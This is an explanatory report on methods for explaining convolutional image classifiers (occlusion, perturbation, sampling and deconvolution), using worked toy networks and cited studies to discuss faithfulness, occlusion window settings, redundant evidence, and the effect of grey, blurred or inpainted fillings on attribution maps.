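# Occlusion, perturbation, sampling and deconvolution as explanations of convolutional networks

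## What does it mean to explain a convolutional network's decision with a picture?

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes by passing them through layers of small filters. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers in the filters, and reading those numbers tells a person almost nothing about why the network classified one photograph as "dog" and another as "sheep". Four families of methods (occlusion, perturbation, sampling and deconvolution) instead produce a picture, either a copy of the input image or a coloured overlay on it, that marks the places the network responded to.

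Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied occlusion and deconvolution to image classifiers. They wanted to know, among other things, whether a classifier had found the object or was relying on the background. The difference can matter a good deal in practice. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of tissue images with artefacts that are unrelated to the disease but correlated with the diagnosis in a small data set. A network can do well on such data by detecting the artefacts, and a picture might reveal this before anyone relies on the network for patients.

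### One image, from pixels to a class score

This invented network is small enough to check by hand but has all the parts that matter later in the report. Its input is a grey image of nine pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It has one two-by-two filter, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right, so it responds to a step from dark on the left to bright on the right.

| Image | Feature map | After ReLU |
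|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2, −0.5 | 2, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | | |

*Convolution* means sliding the filter across the image. At each position, every pixel under the filter is multiplied by the corresponding number in the filter, and the products are added up. At the lower left the sum is (1 + 1) − (0 + 0) = 2. The grid of sums is called a *feature map*, and a real network has many, one for each filter. *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Max pooling* then keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Here the neighbourhood is the whole map, so the result is 2.

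The final layer computes one weighted sum of the pooled values for each class, called the *logit*. In this example, the logit for "edge" is the pooled value, 2, and the logit for "no edge" is always 0. *Softmax* converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probability of "edge" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied works the same way on a larger scale. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, followed by ReLU, pooling and contrast normalisation, to produce 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers reduce these to 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. These numbers pass through two layers of weighted sums and then a softmax over the classes.

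"Class score" can mean the logit or the probability, and one can change while the other stays the same. If the logit for "no edge" dropped from 0 to −1, the probability of "edge" would rise from 0.88 to 0.95 even though the evidence for an edge had not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to maximise a class's logit because an optimiser can raise the class's probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability, so it is worth checking which score a published map shows.

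### Attribution maps and the gradient

An *attribution map*, or heatmap, is an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output of the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines it similarly, as a set of importance scores for the input features. Such a map is local in Samek and colleagues' sense, meaning that it concerns one prediction for one image. They contrast this with global methods, which look for a prototype, the input that maximizes a given output. A prototype of "dog" does little to explain the network's decision about a particular photograph.

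The *gradient saliency map* is the simplest attribution map to define. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a network that is only a weighted sum, S = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. There the size of each weight in w is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one, and the weights of the approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel c, and the map keeps the largest in magnitude:

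M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives at once.

In the nine-pixel network, the logit of 2 came from the lower left window, so the saliency map has a 1 at each of the four pixels there and a 0 at the other five. The derivative at the centre pixel is 1, so the linear approximation predicts that painting that pixel black will lower the logit from 2 to 1. The logit falls only to 1.5, because the upper right window then has the largest response, and max pooling selects it. Painting the lower left window's two left-hand pixels black changes nothing, because they were already black, yet the map has a 1 at those pixels too. The derivative describes the effect of very small changes, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of removing something.

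*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a starker example, the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, yet the derivative at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has already flattened out. This is usually called saturation. Gradients are also noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to a network and found that the gradient for "barbell" fluctuated much faster than the prediction did.

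### Three different questions

People use these pictures to answer questions that sound alike and have different answers.

A researcher may use a picture to answer one of three questions. The first is which pattern in the image strongly activated a feature map deep in the network. Zeiler and Fergus originally used deconvolution for this purpose, and it concerns one part of the network rather than the class the network finally chose. The second is which pixels affect the class score most when they change slightly, which a gradient measures. The third is which regions the decision depended on, meaning how the output would have differed without them. Occlusion tests this directly by covering a region and running the network again.

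Zeiler and Fergus found images in which the strongest feature map responded to one part while the class score depended more on another. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the class score most. In a picture with several people and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, while the class score depended on the dog. They attributed this to the classifier using many feature maps at once. A reader who saw only the picture of the strongest feature might well conclude, wrongly, that the network had recognised the car by its lettering.

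Even saying that a decision "depended on" an input is incomplete without naming the alternative used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 at the starting point, each gets half the credit for the result. If only the second is 0 at the starting point, it gets all the credit, and neither answer is wrong.

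### The four families

| Family | What it changes or propagates | Needs the network's internals? | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers one region at a time and records the change in the class score | No | One forward pass per position of the cover, plus one for the intact image |
| Perturbation | Adjusts a single mask in search of the regions that matter most to the score | Gradients, as usually done | One forward and one backward pass per step of the search |
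| Sampling | Hides many random sets of regions and combines the resulting scores | No | One forward pass per random mask |
| Deconvolution | Sends a chosen activation backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels | Yes: filters and pooling positions | One forward and one backward pass |

A *mask* here is an array that says which parts of the image to keep and which to hide. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) says that methods that change the input have the advantage of needing only forward passes. That is true of occlusion and sampling, but a mask search that follows the gradient also needs backward passes. Running many forward passes can also be slow. Samek and colleagues slid a cover of 32 by 32 pixels across the image in steps of 16, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 positions on a 224 by 224 image if the cover stays inside the frame. On VGG-16, a standard network for image classification,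 they produced 2.4 occlusion maps per second, compared with 204 maps per second for layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one backward pass.

The division into four is a convenience, and surveys group the methods differently. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put gradient saliency in the same class as deconvolution, since both work backwards from an activation. Samek and colleagues place both mask search and Shapley values under occlusion. Shapley values average a region's contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the regions. Sarpong and Commey treat Shapley values as a separate family. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) puts every method that alters the input in a single perturbation category. So "perturbation" in a paper's title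 may refer to any of the first three rows of the table.

"Sampling" is just as ambiguous. In the table, it means drawing random masks. In prediction difference analysis, a method of Zintgraf and colleagues, it means drawing random content to replace a separately chosen patch. The method fills the patch with many values that would be likely given the rest of the image, and averages the network's output over them.

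### Why these methods are heuristics

A *heuristic* here is a procedure with no guarantee that its output has the property people take it to have. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classifies attribution methods as "Heuristic XAI" (XAI is short for explainable AI) and contrasts them with methods that carry formal guarantees. A number in an occlusion map is exactly the difference between two class scores, and anyone can recompute it, but it is doubtful whether that difference shows that the network relied on the occluded region.

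It is doubtful that a drop in the network's score after part of an image is covered shows how important that part was, partly because the altered images are artificial. A dog with a grey square over its head may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Grün and colleagues point out that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square can add features to the image. In their experiments, the colour of the square affected how important the region beneath it seemed.

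If a 224 by 224 image is divided into 49 squares, there are 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, ways to choose which squares to hide. Occlusion with one square at a time tests only 49 of them. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that this misses features that matter only in combination. Random masks test some of the combinations, but the explanation then depends on which masks are drawn. LIME, a method that fits a weighted sum to the scores of randomly altered copies of the input, has this problem. *NeuroRule* (2026) notes that a small change in LIME's sampling can produce a different explanation of the same image.

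Deconvolution has neither problem, because it alters no image and samples nothing. Its weakness is that its backward rule may not follow from any stated criterion. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolution pass matches the gradient except at the ReLU layers, where it applies its own rule, so the result, unlike a gradient, is not the derivative of any particular function. Sarpong and Commey compared methods on nine formal properties, such as giving a score of zero to an input the network ignores, and deconvolution fully satisfies none of them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports that some backward methods produce the same map whichever output the researcher selects. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) ranks the input-changing methods closer to faithful than plain gradients, because they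 measure what the network does when evidence is kept or removed. That seems right, but these methods still measure the network's response to odd images.

### Faithful or merely convincing

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a map reflects what the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They write about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. In one of their examples, an imaginary system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but by design the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

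Nobody can establish that a map is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the network decided. Early work still judged these pictures by eye. Grün and colleagues praised guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, for producing the sharpest pictures of the features that mattered to the classification. Adebayo and colleagues later replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and according to Sarpong and Commey, the guided backpropagation maps looked much the same afterwards. The sharpness therefore came mostly from something other than what the network had learned.

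Researchers disagree about how far they can claim that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong for some input. They would rather establish for which models and which kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers should not claim faithfulness at all without a ground truth to check it against. That seems too strict. When Samek and colleagues removed pixels in the order of importance given by occlusion maps, the class score fell much faster than when they used random maps, and a graded notion of faithfulness can account for that difference.

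## How does covering part of an image show what the network relied on?

Sliding-window occlusion moves a square cover across an image and builds an attribution map from the change in the class score at each position. For each region i,

importance of region i = f(x) − f(x with region i hidden)

where x is the image and f(x) is the score of one class. If covering a dog's head lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3, the head has an importance of 0.6. A negative importance means that the score rose, so whatever was under the square had been counting against the class.

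### Sliding the square

Making a map takes five steps.

1. Run the network on the intact image and write down the class score.
2. Put a square over the top left corner, replacing the pixels there with grey or some other filling.
3. Run the network on the altered image and subtract the new score from the old one.
4. Restore the image, move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the *stride*, and repeat until the square has visited every position.
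5. Enlarge the grid of differences to the size of the image and colour it.

For an image d pixels wide, a square p pixels wide and a stride of s, the square has (d − p)/s + 1 positions along each side, rounded down (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, *SAM*, 2020). With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel square and a stride of 8, there are 192/8 + 1 = 25 positions per side, so the whole map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the intact image.

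| Stride of a 32-pixel square | Positions | Forward passes | Widest object that some square is sure to hide whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 1 pixel |
| 16 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 17 pixels |
| 8 | 25 × 25 | 625 | 25 pixels |
| 1 | 193 × 193 | 37,249 | 32 pixels |

The last column shows why the squares should overlap. If they lie side by side, even a small object can straddle the line between two of them, and no square hides all of it. At least one square is certain to hide the whole object only if the object is at most p − s + 1 pixels wide.

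Samek and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16 work out to about 400 forward passes per second, so 625 passes would take about a second and a half. Covering every pixel separately would take 50,176 passes, or about two minutes. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a much longer time, up to hours for a single image, but that figure comes from Zintgraf and colleagues, whose method runs the network many times for each patch. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) repeats the figure for plain occlusion of single pixels.

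Singh and colleagues describe covering patches of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels as the usual way to save time. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), this divides the amount of computation by the area of the patch, but that is true only if the patches do not overlap. A 5-pixel square that moves one pixel at a time still has 220 × 220 = 48,400 positions on a 224-pixel image.

Researchers also differ on how to turn the grid back into a full-sized picture. Bansal and colleagues assign each difference to the centre of its square and interpolate between the centres. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) instead gives each pixel the average difference over all the squares that contained it. With a 32-pixel square and a stride of 8, 16 squares cover a pixel in the middle of the image, but only one covers a corner pixel.

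### A Pomeranian, a car and five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test images to check whether their classifier relied on the background. For each image, they mapped the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at every position of the square.

The first image shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and when the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". For most other positions the label stayed "Pomeranian". This is fairly good evidence that the network did not recognise the dog in this photograph by its surroundings, because it should then have kept the label with the face hidden. The map of labels also shows the network's second choice, which a fall in probability does not reveal.

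The second image was the car whose wheel mattered more to the class score than its text. For all three images, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5, the top convolutional layer, as they moved the square. The activity fell when the square covered the part of the image highlighted in their deconvolution picture, and they took this as support for such pictures.

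They concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". Three images cannot establish that the model does this in general. If a classifier relied on the background in a third of all photographs, the chance that three random photographs would all show it relying on the object is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent.

In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to study the layers inside the network. They tested whether the network relates the left eye of one dog to the left eye of another, although it has no built-in mechanism for matching parts. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For each photograph, they subtracted the features of the covered image from those of the original and kept only the sign of each difference. Then they counted how often the signs disagreed between two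 photographs. A low count means that covering the part changed the features of both photographs in similar ways.

| Covered region | Disagreement at layer 5 | Disagreement at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random regions | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, covering the eyes or the nose produced more consistent changes than covering random regions did, and Zeiler and Fergus inferred "some degree of correspondence" between parts. But five photographs make only ten pairs, and each photograph appears in four of them, so the ten comparisons are not independent. The range for the nose also overlaps the range for random regions.

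The position of the eyes in the photographs could also explain the result at layer 5. The features there form 256 maps of 6 by 6, so each number corresponds to a place in the image. If the dogs' eyes lay in roughly the same place in all five photographs, covering them would change the same numbers each time, even if the network had learned nothing about eyes. Layer 7 has no such grid, and there the advantage of the eyes and nose almost vanishes. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this is because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The five photographs are not enough to show which explanation is right. Covering the same place in photographs where the eyes lie elsewhere would be a better test.

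### What the settings do to the map

Ancona and colleagues used grey squares of several sizes to make occlusion maps of one photograph. Only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. They attribute this to the network's non-linearity, which makes the result depend heavily on how many pixels are covered at once.

Bansal and colleagues show the effect more clearly with a tennis ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels. The ball was 84 pixels across in one image and 19 in another, and they tried squares of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels on both. For the large ball, the maps were blank with the three smallest squares. Even the 29-pixel square hides only about 15 percent of that ball, and the network evidently still recognised it from the rest. For the small ball, the marked area grew with the square until it was larger than the ball. This happens because a 53-pixel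 square touches a 19-pixel ball at 19 + 53 − 1 = 71 positions in each direction and hides it completely at 35 of them, so the map shows the ball smeared out by the width of the square.

They measured the effect on 1,735 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping the stride at 3. Maps made with a 29-pixel square often differed considerably from maps made with the other four sizes. Changing the patch size altered occlusion maps more than changing the settings of two other methods altered their maps, but going from 5 to 53 pixels is a drastic change, and occlusion would have looked less sensitive over a narrower range. Changing a 53-pixel square by one pixel left the maps nearly identical. Even so, on ordinary networks, scores for how well the maps located the object varied by about 10 percent of their average. Networks trained to withstand small changes to individual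 pixels did not give clearly steadier occlusion maps, perhaps because this training does not make them robust to a missing square.

More recent work mostly chooses the window by judgement. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to recordings of brain activity, with windows of 50 samples that overlap by half. It describes this length as a compromise, since a long window blurs local patterns and a short one may not disturb a pattern spread out over time. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) has a firmer basis because its signals come from the electricity supply. Its window covers exactly one cycle, the shortest stretch whose removal deletes a full period of a repeating disturbance. Photographs have no such natural unit because the same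 object can appear at any size. It seems sensible to make maps with several sizes of square and to distrust a feature that appears with only one of them.

The map also depends on whether it uses logits or probabilities, since the probability of a class can rise merely because another class's logit falls. Suppose the logit is 4 for "Pomeranian" and 2 for "tennis ball", all other logits are much lower, and covering the ball lowers only the logit for "tennis ball", to 0. The ball's importance for "Pomeranian" is then −0.10 in a map of probabilities and 0 in a map of logits. The probability map is better for explaining why the network predicted this class rather than another, and the logit map for explaining what contributed to the class's own score.

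When the network is very confident, a large drop in a logit may also barely change the probability. If the logit for "Pomeranian" is 10 higher than that of the only other class, and covering an ear lowers it by 3, the probability falls by less than 0.001. If it starts only 2 higher, the same drop lowers the probability by 0.61. Bansal and colleagues used probabilities, as Zeiler and Fergus had, while *Bridging Human and Model Attention* uses logits.

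### Two patches

A toy network whose input image has only two patches, A and B, shows what occlusion can and cannot detect. The network's score depends only on which patches are visible. In one version, either patch alone is enough for a score of 1, as when a photograph shows two copies of the same object. In the other, the score is 1 only when both patches are visible.

| Visible patches | Score if either suffices | Score if both are needed |
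|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A single ReLU is enough to build each version. If a and b are each 1 when their patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the "either suffices" score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and the "both needed" score is ReLU(a + b − 1).

Occlusion starts with both patches visible and hides one at a time. If either patch alone is enough for a score of 1, hiding one leaves the score at 1, so each has an importance of 0. If both are needed, hiding either one lowers the score to 0, so each has an importance of 1. The two importances then add up to 2, although hiding the entire image lowers the score by only 1. Occlusion gives the expected answer when the patches contribute separately. For example, if each visible patch added 0.5 to the score, each would have an importance of 0.5.

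The double counting follows from a general result. Ancona and colleagues proved that one-at-a-time importances add up correctly for every group of pixels only when the network behaves like a weighted sum. In any other network, the effect of hiding some pair of pixels together differs from the sum of the effects of hiding each one separately. A map has one number for each pixel, so its numbers cannot match both the separate effects and the joint effect.

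They also measured the size of this problem in practice. For each image, they drew 100 random groups of n pixels and compared the sum of the pixels' importances with the actual change in the score when all n were removed. For occlusion, the two correlated well when groups were very small, but in all their experiments the correlation fell steadily as n grew. On simple networks it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. An occlusion map is therefore a reasonable guide to the few pixels that matter most individually, but it predicts the effect of removing a large part of the image less well.

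Redundant evidence is a harder problem than double counting because it does not show up in the map. The "either suffices" network gives the same score as a network that ignores the image and always outputs 1, except when both patches are hidden. Hiding one patch at a time never produces that case, so the measurements are the same for both networks, and no analysis of them could tell the networks apart. An importance of zero means only that hiding the region alone did not change the score. The network may still have used the region. For instance, the text on Zeiler and Fergus's car might have mattered a great deal if the wheel had also been hidden.

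Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only one of the many possible settings of the other regions, the one in which they are all visible. They add that the estimate is unbiased if what is inside the patch is independent of what is outside it. If they mean statistical independence, that condition is too weak, because a patch's effect on the score must also not depend on which other patches are visible. Even if patches A and B appeared in photographs independently of each other, occlusion would not show that A adds 1 to the score whenever B is hidden.

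Gradients do not help here. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. When both inputs are fully present, the derivative with respect to each is also zero.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, constructed redundancy beyond toy networks, in a network trained on ImageNet. They placed two patches on a background of noise and adjusted the pixels with an optimiser, aiming for either patch alone to give the same class score as both together. They point out that judging importance by removal assigns each such patch zero importance, although one might prefer to credit both equally. They did not test occlusion itself, and patches made by an optimiser don't show how common redundancy is in photographs.

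Ancona and colleagues found that occluding a handwritten zero one pixel at a time gave little importance to the empty space in its middle. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave that space high importance. The researchers then removed pixels in each method's order of importance. The occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They explain that no single pixel in the empty middle matters much by itself, but removing several together lowers the score.

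Medical images may well have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares maps on 45 scans of whole tissue slides with tumours. It measures the probability that a map ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Occlusion scored 0.625, against 0.949 for the paper's own method, which did better on every slide. A tumour can fill many patches, and if a classifier needs only a few of them to recognise cancer, its output will hardly change when one is covered. This probably explains part of the low score, but squares of an unsuitable size could also lower it, and the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the winning method.

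A larger square can hide redundant regions all at once if they are close together, which is presumably why the large tennis ball appeared only with the larger squares. It does not help with two objects in opposite corners, because a square that covered both would cover nearly everything else. One could instead hide two squares at a time. With 49 squares there are 1,176 pairs, which is few enough to test, but pairs would miss evidence that appears in three places, just as single squares miss evidence that appears in two. Testing all groups of three takes another 18,424 forward passes and would still miss evidence that appears in four places.

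## What should replace the pixels that are hidden?

An occlusion map depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. A convolutional network's filters need a value at every position, and every value is a colour. Even zero is usually a mid-grey, because most programs subtract the average colour of the training images from a picture before passing it to the network.

Painting over pixels can create an edge that wasn't in the image. The nine-pixel network from the start of the report gives an all-white image, which has no edge, a logit of 0 for "edge". Painting the left column grey (0.5) makes the two left-hand windows sum to (1 + 1) − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the logit rises to 1. The left column then has an importance of −1, as if its white pixels had been evidence against an edge. Its importance would be −2 with black paint and 0 with white paint.

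The effect can be drastic in real networks. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a freight car that a network recognised with a probability of 0.832. Greying out part of the car lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The background is unlikely to have mattered more than the car, so the grey itself probably caused most of the second drop.

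### The choice of filling

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the results for each part. The choices are independent, so a researcher can change the values that replace hidden pixels and keep everything else. Sliding-window occlusion, for example, sets a region to zero, observes the prediction and removes one region at a time. With different replacement values it would still be sliding-window occlusion, but its scores would measure something different.

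| Filling | Question that the map then answers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | What if a flat patch of this colour lay here? | Adds edges and a colour, and can leave a telling outline |
| Blur | What if the fine detail were gone? | Leaves rough shapes and colours, so importance may come out too low |
| Noise | What if the region held random speckle? | Adds a strong texture of its own |
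| Patches from other photographs | What if this part came from another picture? | Ignores the surroundings, so the patch may not fit |
| Generated content | What if the region looked as its surroundings suggest? | May put the evidence back, and depends on the generator |

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four of these fillings on 1,000 photographs of birds. They traced each bird with a segmentation program, filled its outline and passed the result to Inception-v3, a standard classifier. Inception-v3 classified 92.3 percent of the intact photographs correctly. It still classified 26.4 percent correctly when the bird was blurred, 13.3 percent when it was filled with grey, 8.9 percent when a generator replaced it with background, and 4.4 percent when it was filled with noise.

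They conclude that blurred or greyed birds remain three times as recognisable as birds replaced by generated content. Their figures support this for blur, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5. Noise has a low figure but isn't necessarily the best filling, because the speckle may push the classifier towards other classes without removing more of the bird. Blur clearly removes too little. When they blurred 2,000 whole images, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

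A grey square also marks too large an area. On 1,000 images, Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-by-53-pixel square over areas outside the hand-drawn box around the object. The probability changed by 0.09 on average when the square was grey and by 0.04 when it was filled with generated content. Some of that change may be genuine, since a network can use the background, but the difference between the two averages comes only from the filling. This explains why grey squares often produce a large blob around an object.

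### Averaging over what could have been there

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, treat the hidden patch as unknown. Their *prediction difference analysis* averages the class probability over the patch's plausible contents:

p(c | rest) = Σ p(v | rest) × p(c | v, rest)

Here c is the class, "rest" is the visible part of the image, and the sum runs over the possible contents v of the patch. The evidence that the patch supplied is then a difference in log odds:

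evidence = log₂ odds(c | whole image) − log₂ odds(c | rest), where odds = p / (1 − p)

The unit is the bit, and losing one bit means that the odds halve.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the patch covers an ear. Given the surroundings, contents that keep the probability at 0.9 have a weight of 0.8, and contents that lower it to 0.3 have a weight of 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The odds fall from 9 to about 3.5, and the evidence is 3.17 − 1.83, or about 1.3 bits. If a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.2, the odds would fall to 0.25 and the same formula would give about 5.2 bits. The map made with grey patches would show almost four times as much evidence for the ear, and a reader couldn't tell from it how much of that was due to the grey.

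Log odds also reduce the problem that a very confident network's probability barely moves. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the log odds by 3.5 bits, while an equal fall from 0.50 to 0.41 lowers them by only 0.5. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two logits, converted to bits.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging the network's output over the plausible contents of the hidden pixels, given the visible ones, is the only kind of removal consistent with the axioms of probability. If the outputs are probabilities, the law of total probability requires this average to be the probability of the class given the visible pixels alone. The argument is strong if one wants to know what the visible pixels imply, but weaker if one wants to know what the network computed, because the network never computes a probability for an image with an unknown patch.

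In practice, nobody knows the true distribution of contents. Zintgraf and colleagues approximated it with a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over many pixel values at once. They usually hid a patch of 10 by 10 pixels inside a 14 by 14 square and drew ten fillings that fitted the surrounding pixels in the square. They repeated this for every patch position and gave each pixel the average evidence from all the patches that contained it. On a 224-pixel image this takes 215 × 215 × 10 = 462,250 forward passes. One image took 20 minutes on the classifier AlexNet, 30 on GoogLeNet and 70 on VGG. An earlier version of the method, in Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling's *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), drew 20 fillings per patch and needed up to five hours.

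The frame between the two squares is only two pixels wide. Its 96 pixels can help predict which colours continue into the patch, but they give little information about whether the patch belongs to a dog. The method therefore averages over plausible textures more than over plausible objects. According to the paper, better generative models should improve it.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden pixels with patches from the same place in other photographs, regardless of the surrounding pixels. The resulting maps gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone. Replacements that fitted the surrounding pixels gave maps more concentrated on the object, though the researchers judged this by eye.

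A patch thus stands out in such a map only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an advantage, since predictable pixels are redundant. But a network may well rely on predictable pixels, and the map then understates their influence.

### Filling the hole with a generative model

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) replaced the bell curve with an inpainter, or infiller, a neural network trained to fill holes in photographs. It uses the whole visible image instead of a narrow frame. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and compared six fillings. The two made by neural networks left the correct class with a higher probability than average colour, blur or noise did. They took this as a success because hiding scattered pixels should not remove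 the object.

The experiment with birds used the opposite standard, under which a filling succeeded if the classifier no longer recognised the class. Both standards make sense, because scattered holes leave the bird in the picture while a bird-shaped hole removes it. It is much less clear what a good filling should do for a square that covers half of a dog's face.

Agarwal and Nguyen added an infiller to three existing methods, including LIME. They examined 100,000 images that LIME had made by greying out random regions of 200 photographs. The classifier's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) for about 20.5 percent of them, compared with 0.3 percent if all thousand labels were equally common. When the infiller filled those regions instead, the labels were spread almost evenly. A weighted sum fitted to the grey images therefore partly describes how the classifier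 responds to puzzle-like patterns created by the greying.

The infiller, however, could convincingly replace an object but not its background. Agarwal and Nguyen tested it on 50 photographs of birds. It produced believable background when they removed the bird, but feathers and beaks when they removed everything else, because it had not been trained to generate a scene around an object. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the quality of the explanation.

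A better generator may restore the evidence that the researcher meant to remove. In the two-patch network that needs both patches, suppose A and B are the wheels of a bicycle, which always appear together. A grey square over B lowers the score from 1 to 0, but a perfect infiller redraws the wheel and the score stays at 1. The same happens with A, so both wheels get an importance of 0 although the network needs both. If the infiller restored the wheel in 80 percent of its fillings, the importance would be 0.2.

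The zeros are misleading about what the network used, although they can be defended on the grounds that the second wheel adds no information to an image that already shows the first. Infilling does not help when either patch alone is enough for a score of 1, because the importances are then 0 whatever replaces the hidden pixels.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran into this problem with real photographs when they combined LIME with LaMa, a fairly small and fast infiller. In a photograph of rose hips, the regions that LIME hid did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from the traces left at the border. They therefore enlarged each hidden region by a few pixels. In one example, an object remained visible without enlargement but disappeared when the hidden region was enlarged by 8 pixels, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

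Enlargement has a drawback that they do not consider. Expanding a square from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 makes its area 2.25 times as large, so a region can get credit for what lies next to it. Enlargement also removes only the traces at the border. If the infiller can predict a second wheel from the first, hiding a few more pixels around the second will not stop the infiller from drawing it again.

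Lindl and colleagues also measured how natural the altered images were. They used the Fréchet inception distance to compare 10,000 photographs with 50,000 altered versions. This measure compares the statistics of features that a classifier extracts from each set of images, and a lower value means the sets are more similar.

| Filling | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|
| Average colour of each region | 30.5 |
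| DeepFill, the infiller that Agarwal and Nguyen used | 56.5 |
| LaMa | 6.7 |

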